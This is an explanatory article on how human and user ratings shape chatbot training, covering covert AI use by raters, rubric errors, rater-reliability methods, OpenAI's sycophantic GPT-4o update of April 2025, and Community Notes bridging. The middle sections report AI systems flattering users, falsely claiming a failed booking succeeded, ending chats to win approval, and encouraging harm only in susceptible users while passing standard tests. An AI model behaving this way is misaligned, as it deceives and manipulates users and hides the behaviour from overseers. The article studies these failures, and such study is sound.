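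To catch raters who use chatbots, reviewers look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and suspiciously quick work. The first two signs appear only in written comments. A score of 5 out of 7 looks the same whether it came from a person or a chatbot, so a reviewer can follow the instructions and still approve a copied score. A reviewer following the same instructions could also suspect an honest person who writes quickly and uses many em dashes.

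The work is repetitive but pays well, with one contractor reporting more than $50 an hour on Project Lily. The rater who admitted using AI told Cox they "just needed a little boost". Better evidence about time pressure comes from people who rate Google's AI products. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google supplier, for a Guardian article. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article in full. One worker had 30 minutes per task, later cut to 15, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

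Google also stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater had to check the accuracy of an answer about astrophysics despite having no knowledge of the subject. Someone in that position can guess or ask a chatbot, and the chatbot's rating may well be better than the guess. Google says the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models, so these accounts are evidence about working conditions, not about the reward used to train its chatbot, Gemini.

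### How common covert AI use is

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models for their tasks is now old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise synthetic text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the figure might not hold for tasks less suited to AI. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) put the figure at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

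Newer figures are of a similar size. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. It also reports a survey of researchers, in which 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI use. That is a share of researchers, not of workers, and may largely reflect which researchers were looking for AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

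None of these studies covers contractors who score chatbot answers. Contractors on projects like OpenAI's may use AI less than Mechanical Turk workers did, because they risk losing well-paid jobs. Or they may use it more, because chatbots have improved a lot since 2023.

### Why copied ratings do more damage than careless ones

Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to each other. If the same holds for ratings, a single rating copied from an AI may be no worse than a rater's own, but thousands of them would do harm because they would look independent while sharing the same errors.

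Suppose a third of raters copy one chatbot, the others err independently, and the chatbot errs about as often as they do. Both raters are copying in about one pair in nine, so the average correlation between raters' errors is about 1/9. By the formula for the effective number of raters, even 10,000 people then count as no more than 9 independent raters. The benefit of raters using several different chatbots would be limited, because Kohli found that different models share many of their errors.

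The reward model pools ratings from the whole dataset, so individual raters' odd tastes mostly cancel out, even though no developer collects 10,000 ratings of one answer. But if raters copied their ratings from a chatbot that favours long answers, those ratings would all be skewed the same way. If that chatbot were ChatGPT, OpenAI would be training its next model partly on the preferences of an earlier one. A developer could openly permit AI help and record its use, which would at least show which ratings share a source.

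### Rubrics, or one expert's judgement applied many times

Intermediaries also sell rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer, whose design creates shared errors. Gold describes how Mercor's experts write a rubric after consulting others in their field. The experts then grade responses with it, and training pushes the model towards high grades. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who does this work, draws on cases from her own career, such as a parent asking whether a child with a fever should see a doctor.

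A rubric for that question might give five points for asking the child's age, three for listing the symptoms that need urgent care and two for avoiding alarming language. Other people or an AI grader can then apply it to any number of answers. In the hour it takes to compare a few answers, a doctor could write criteria for grading 10,000.

A mistake in a rubric affects every grade based on it. If the fever rubric leaves out a dangerous symptom, none of the 10,000 grades will account for it, whereas one misjudged comparison among HelpSteer3's 40,000 will probably be outweighed by other ratings. Hiring more graders won't correct the omission, because their errors are perfectly correlated. Over-optimisation makes the problem worse. Awarding a point for recommending a doctor's visit is sensible when a baby has a fever, but a policy trained on such points may learn to recommend a visit for every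 minor cold.

Chiao would probably catch that if she read the answers, since she told Gold that she steps in when a response seems misleading or alarmist. A rubric covers only the problems its writer anticipated. Consulting colleagues catches one expert's mistakes but not those the profession shares, and it doesn't help much with taste. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for making models funnier, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, concluded that it needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place.

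Rubrics have a large advantage over ordinary ratings because they are easier to correct. A developer who finds the missing symptom can add a line to the rubric and regrade everything, but thousands of comparisons that reflect the same misunderstanding are hard to find and correct.

### Test questions and duplicate ratings

The simplest check on raters is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Suppose each rater gets 20 of these and must answer at least 16 correctly. Someone who guesses between two options has a 0.6% chance of passing, while an honest rater who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. But chatbots can often answer questions that have undisputed answers. If a chatbot gets 95% of them right, a rater who copies it has a 99.7% chance of passing, higher than the honest rater's. The test also can't reveal a rater's mistake if the developer makes the same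 one. If the answer key rewards hedging, the developer will remove raters who rightly object to it.

Giving the same comparison to two raters is a way to check their work without an answer key. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both are right on 64% of two-way comparisons and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If both copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time.

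Raters can also reach agreement by talking. At GlobalLogic, a second person rated the same item, and if their scores differed, the two met to agree on one. A worker told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". Discussion can improve accuracy, as the article acknowledges, but a developer who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the two found the right answer or one gave in.

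### Estimating each rater's error rates

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the raters' reliability together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference ratings. Each rater gets a confusion matrix, a table with a probability for every combination of true answer and reported answer. The table can show, for instance, that a rater often reports a tie when one response is better.

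The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. The first uses the current tables to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one:

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of items whose true answer is $t$, $y_j$ is rater $j$'s vote, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ votes that way when $t$ is true. The second step uses the probabilities from the first to recalculate every table and the values of $\pi_t$. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

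For example, three raters might have current estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, with A and B equally likely to be better before any votes are counted. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that A is better is 0.144/0.180, or 80%, so the method favours A even though most raters chose B. In the second step, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

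Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters err independently given the true answer. Suppose five raters each judge ten comparisons, and three of them copy a chatbot that is wrong on the last three. The other two work alone and make one mistake each, one on comparison 1 and the other on comparison 2. The copiers form a majority every time, so the method starts by treating the chatbot's answers as the truth.

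| Raters | Actually right | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three who copy the chatbot | 7 of 10 | 100% |
| Two who work alone | 9 of 10 | 60% |

More rounds don't change the result, because the method now estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100%. If it had counted their three votes as one, the majority would have been right on all ten comparisons.

Huang and colleagues then give a comparison more weight in training when reliable raters agree about it, and they report better results than standard methods. This makes sense when raters make careless mistakes independently, but if all the raters of a comparison copied the same wrong answer, it would receive the greatest possible weight. The method also assumes that every comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that only one answer can be correct, but the method would still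 treat a rater with an unusual and defensible standard, like the strict psychiatrist in the mental health study, as unreliable.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer can also pay people more when their ratings match their colleagues'. If everyone else is honest and careful, the easiest way to match them is to be honest and careful too. But the scheme pays raters for predicting their colleagues' ratings, even when they think those ratings will be wrong. Suppose a rater spots an error in a fluent answer and expects three in four colleagues to miss it. Marking the answer down will match a randomly chosen colleague 25% of the time, and praising it will do so 75% of the time. The rater therefore earns less by reporting the error, which is the information the developer most needs.

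Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) study what happens when raters can match each other by using AI in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Correlated agreement, an existing scheme, gives a bonus when two raters agree on the same question and a penalty when their answers to different questions match. A rater who always answers "A" gains nothing because the penalties cancel the bonuses, but raters who copy the same chatbot do gain, because their answers match on each question and vary between questions. In preference data they examined, GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to the human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

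Their solution is for the developer to ask a chatbot the same questions, group the questions by its answer, and apply the bonuses and penalties separately within each group. Where the chatbot chose A, two raters who copied it will have chosen A nearly everywhere, so they match across different questions about as often as on the same one and score close to zero. Two honest raters will each reject A on some of these comparisons, often the same ones, which earns them a positive score.

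To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts, and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each kind made up as much as 20% of the group. The table shows how often each method scored a real rater above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

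| Method | Average | Worst-tenth cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, adjusted for GPT-4's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In a tenth of the trials, each of the first three methods scored at or below the figure in the last column, so it tended to rank cheats above real raters. The adjusted method was much steadier, but the condition it depends on held consistently only when the developer and the cheats used the same model. In practice the developer would have to guess which model the cheats used. The models tested are also old, and a model that predicted human preferences better would make honest raters harder to tell from cheats. Zhang and colleagues add that the method may not catch people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's.

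The adjustment doesn't correct mistakes that honest raters share. If half the raters misread a guideline in the same way, their agreement has nothing to do with a chatbot, and the method rewards them for it. To find such errors, a developer needs a standard from outside the group, such as a specialist who re-judges a small random sample with plenty of time and without seeing the earlier scores. That is slow and expensive, and the verdict may depend on which specialist the developer hires.

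### Deliberately bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes choose at random and sometimes pick the worst answer on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material.

For one person acting alone, that is probably right. Suppose that 70% of honest raters would prefer A to B. If 5% of all raters answer at random, A's share falls to 69%. If the same 5% instead always choose the answer they think is worse, it falls to about 68%, and A still wins comfortably. The usual checks also work best against a lone saboteur, who disagrees with everyone else. Dawid–Skene can even extract information from a rater who is reliably wrong, by treating that person's vote for A as evidence for B.

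The protection weakens if several raters make the same bad choices. It also depends on more than one person rating the same comparison, since a single rating can't reveal disagreement. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were rated only once.

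## User ratings as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can also rate the answers they get. Huge numbers of them do so without pay, and they have no reason to copy another chatbot's opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

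OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* shortly after the release, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

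### What OpenAI changed in the model

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

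### How a mixture of rewards changes its favourite answer

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest answer's combined score is $1 - 0.8w$ and the flattering answer's is $0.6 + 0.3w$. The flattering answer scores higher when $w$ is above $0.4/1.1$, or about 36%.

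| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose approval starts with 20% of the weight and two teams each propose a change that adds 10 percentage points. Either change alone raises approval's weight to 30%, and the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes the weight reaches 40% and the flattering answer scores higher, even though each team tested its own change properly.

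The stated weight can also mislead, because a reward's influence depends on how widely its scores vary. If the approval scores were twice as large (0.4 and 1.8), the flattering answer would win once the approval reward's weight reached about 22%.

The combined scores at 30% and 40% differ only slightly, but training can turn small differences into large changes in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for an idealised version of RLHF with a penalty on drifting from the starting model:

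$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $k$ sets how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. Suppose the model initially gives each answer half the time and $k$ is 50. Training reduces the flattering answer to about 3% of replies if approval has 30% of the weight, but raises it to about 88% if approval has 40%.

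OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each reward signal, but Meta has done so for a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a Llama model, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed in the weight, 0, 0.1 or 0.3, on a reward model that predicted whether users would react to an answer with a heart. Meta then gave each version to a different group of real users.

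| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the largest weight on hearts learned to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time.

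The reward model predicted clicks on the heart very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI tested the April update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the offline evaluations in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

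OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results with those of the old one. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so it should do well on that measure whether users are rewarding good advice or flattery. Return visits are a more independent measure, but people may also come back for the flattery.

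The third check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

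The update had good metrics, but a few people had a negative impression of it. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

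The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Why millions of sincere ratings can mislead

Most people never rate an answer. In Meta's data, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and these clustered in uses such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose that, out of a million people, 90% prefer an honest answer to a flattering one. If one in 1,000 of that majority clicks thumbs-up, the honest answer gets 900. If one in 50 of the others does, the flattering answer gets 2,000, which is 69% of the clicks, even though only 10% of people prefer it. With a hundred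 times as many users, the share would still be 69%, but the result would look more certain.

A second problem is that people rate an answer before they know whether it helped them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less ready to take their side. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been right (by 25% on the rating scale) and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 10%). They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

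The study recorded intentions just after the chat, so it can't show whether anyone's relationships suffered. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault in these conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In a separate experiment, participants read about disputes in which most people online had blamed the user, and the sycophantic answers had larger effects in the same direction. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title includes a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total.

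It is also hard to tell from a click what the user was approving of. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with models that Meta trained to predict thumbs-up for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rated only the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor favoured flattery. And the predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, so it could give a poor answer a high score because the previous answer was good. These are all examples of hidden context, as are the unrecorded standards of paid raters.

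Shapira and colleagues suggest another difference between users and paid raters. Users judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, which often contain their own mistaken beliefs. Someone else rating the same answers may not share those beliefs. The researchers therefore conjecture that rewards based on users' ratings favour sycophancy more, but they did not test this.

Using other raters would not entirely remove the problem. The researchers tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an AI's reply. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. So a primary reward can reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others.

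### Models that learned which users to flatter

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could happen if developers trained models directly on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models to simulate the users. They started with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received good or bad ratings, and was trained on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.

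In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and it learned to encourage them because they rated it well for doing so.

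The researchers then made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

The arithmetic of the reward explains why. Suppose 2% of users approve only when a chatbot encourages harm, and the other 98% only when it gives sensible advice. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice earns approval 98% of the time, one that always encourages harm earns it 2% of the time, and one that adapts to each kind of user earns it every time. An A/B test averaged over all users would show the chatbot that targets the 2% as slightly better than the one that always gives sensible advice.

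Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

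These results show that such training can produce targeting, but not that it has done so in a real product. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and the users' background descriptions initially made the susceptible ones sound gullible. The effect persisted when the descriptions were changed to avoid this. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are now old and small.

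The later experiment by Han and colleagues did involve real users, and its effects were much milder. The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the researchers grouped the results by what people used the chatbot for, and this breakdown can't show whether it treated vulnerable people differently.

A developer would need to look for such people deliberately. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to visibly affect the average.

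### What OpenAI established and what it changed

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence that it added the thumbs signal, had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and released the model despite some testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part". It also found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI doesn't mention doing this in either account.

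Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. GG complicates this explanation, because it was already sycophantic before the April update. Thumbs ratings may have contributed to GG's sycophancy too, since OpenAI's first account describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings in this way before, which surprised him. OpenAI has not said how the new signal differed from its earlier use of the ratings, so it remains unclear how much the new signal contributed to the update's sycophancy.

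The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain known limitations when it announced updates, even small ones. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. The company still had a commercial reason to favour answers that people like. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

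Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific change to the reward, which is to subtract a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example with 40% of the weight on approval, a penalty of 0.04 would reduce the flattering answer from 88% of replies to the original 50%. This method requires software that reliably detects such agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes during training.

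Han and colleagues suggest counting user approval only when an answer is already helpful enough. Requiring a main reward of at least 0.8 would rule out the flattering answer, however much users liked it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour the model was exploiting and count it against the answer.

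Meta's team working on AI characters (Nie and colleagues) stopped using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward and now uses them only as an extra score when selecting answers to train on. The team also learned to distrust a reward that rises too fast. In one version, a reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, but real users engaged less, so the team recommends keeping that figure below 65%. The team still measures success by how much people use the product. But a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though loneliness or distress may have led them to use it more.

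### Would one expert have caught it?

An expert would probably have marked down the reply about the soggy cereal cafe. By the test of a single careful rater, the reward therefore failed because of how OpenAI combined judgements. OpenAI's primary reward was apparently already discouraging such answers, so adding an expert's score would have helped only if it was weighted heavily enough to override the users' ratings.

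An expert comparing one pair of answers at a time might also have missed the problem, because a little praise is harmless in a single reply and becomes grating only when repeated over many. The testers who noticed something had spent a long time with the model, though not all of them could say what was wrong. This helped them because they could judge its behaviour as a whole, without relying on the user ratings it had learned to attract.

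Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over these testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI has not revealed how often testers disliked versions that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. An objection would then be right only a quarter of the time. That would still justify delaying an update to find out what the testers had noticed, but not cancelling it.

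## Rewarding agreement across opposing groups: Community Notes

A reward based on thumbs-up ratings counts every click equally. Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts on the social network X, instead uses a method called bridging. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them, but X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

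In 2025 researchers including some of X's staff proposed using the bridging score as a reward for training AI models. This is still a proposal, but since September 2025 AI systems have been writing notes for X's volunteers to rate, and two studies have measured how well these systems do.

### How volunteers write and rate notes

Twitter, now X, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 volunteers on the first day. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with four of the system's designers, explains why they abandoned simple totals. They wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would accept. They had also decided to publish the code and all the ratings, and a public vote count is easy to manipulate.

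Volunteers begin by rating other people's notes and must earn the right to write their own, which they can lose if others find their notes unhelpful. They write anonymously because early volunteers didn't want their names attached to corrections of people such as the president. Raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. X's staff have no tool for promoting or hiding a particular note, but if the system goes wrong, they can fix it or switch it off.

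In Coyne's terms, the volunteers have authority because the company has agreed to accept their verdicts. They don't meet his other condition, because they chose to take part and aren't a representative sample of any larger group.

### Separating helpfulness from taking sides

The algorithm turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to predict each of them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

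$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$. The first term, $\mu$, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is compared with others. The number $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint, and $f_n$ represents the note's slant. Their product raises the predicted rating when the user and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures the approval it gets from people regardless of their side.

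The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers together so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, and two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative values correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

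Suppose that $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone and that every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Every +1 rater approves of a certain note and no −1 rater does. To predict both groups correctly, the algorithm needs

$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0.3$, and subtracting them gives $f_n = 0.5$. The equations don't include the number of raters on each side, so the score is still 0.3 even if 80% of raters are at +1 and 80% of all ratings are therefore favourable. If 70% of raters on each side approve of another note, its average rating is 0.7 on both sides, so it has no slant and its score is 0.5.

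Under X's basic rule for displaying a note, $i_n$ must be above 0.4 and $f_n$ must be between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The table applies this rule to both notes and a third, assuming that 80% of raters are at +1.

| Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Overall approval | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
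| 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 30% | 86% | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |

A system that added up approvals would rank the first note above the second, and so would a pooled Borda count if the larger side liked the first note better. The third note shows that bridging, at least in this simple form, doesn't require a majority on each side. The score in the example is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, so high approval on one side can make up for much disapproval on the other. X has an additional filter for notes whose support is too one-sided.

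The formula also uses only one number to represent viewpoint. If that number mostly captures the difference between left and right, the formula gives no extra weight to groups that differ in some other way. The poorer students who needed to hear about Pell Grants would gain from bridging only if their ratings gave them a different viewpoint number from richer students.

The real algorithm also applies a penalty, called regularisation, that pulls all the numbers towards zero. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times heavier than the one on $f_n$, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint where it can. Li and Bakker point out that the penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Suppose the pull on $i_n$ is as strong as five extra ratings at the baseline of 0.2. The note with 70% approval on both sides would then score 0.25 after five ratings and exactly 0.4 after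 20, so it would need more than 20 ratings to appear.

### Training an AI writer on the score

Li, De and colleagues call their proposal reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The developer would first train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note. The developer would then combine the predictions into an expected $i_n$ and use it as the reward for an AI model that writes notes.

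Suppose the model drafts two notes about a politician's misleading photograph. One gives only the time and place of the photograph, and the reward model predicts average ratings of 0.8 from +1 users and 0.6 from −1 users. The other adds a jibe at the politician, which raises the predicted rating from +1 users to 0.95 and lowers the one from −1 users to 0.3. With the same baseline as before, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.425, so training would teach the model to leave out the jibe. If the reward were instead the average rating and 80% of raters were at +1, the note with the jibe would score 0.82 and the one without it 0.76.

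Predicting each group's ratings is more complicated than training the reward model to predict $i_n$ directly, but it keeps more information, much as distributional preference learning does. A developer can then see why a note scored badly, or change the rule for combining the groups without retraining the predictor.

Parts of this plan already exist. X announced an interface for AI note writers on 1 July 2025, in a post that PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes* (2025) reproduces. Analytics India Magazine reports that an AI writer must pass an admission threshold and can't rate other writers' notes, which leaves people to judge the notes. The bridging score and the public record of ratings also exist, so only the reward model and the training are still proposals. X does not disclose who runs the AI accounts or which models they use, and since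 the ratings are public, an operator could already be training on them.

### How AI-written notes have done

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all the AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. R Street is a US think tank that uses the results to argue against new AI regulation, but it worked from X's public data. In those seven months, the 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

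| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Displayed, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The status "needs more ratings" also covers notes that X's additional filter holds back because their support is too one-sided. In R Street's figures for AI notes, only 7,040 were waiting simply because too few people had rated them. By subtraction, the filter was holding back about 15,500, nearly half of everything the AI accounts wrote. One-sided support may therefore help explain why so many notes are undecided, although R Street attributes this mainly to a shortage of raters and says that most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict.

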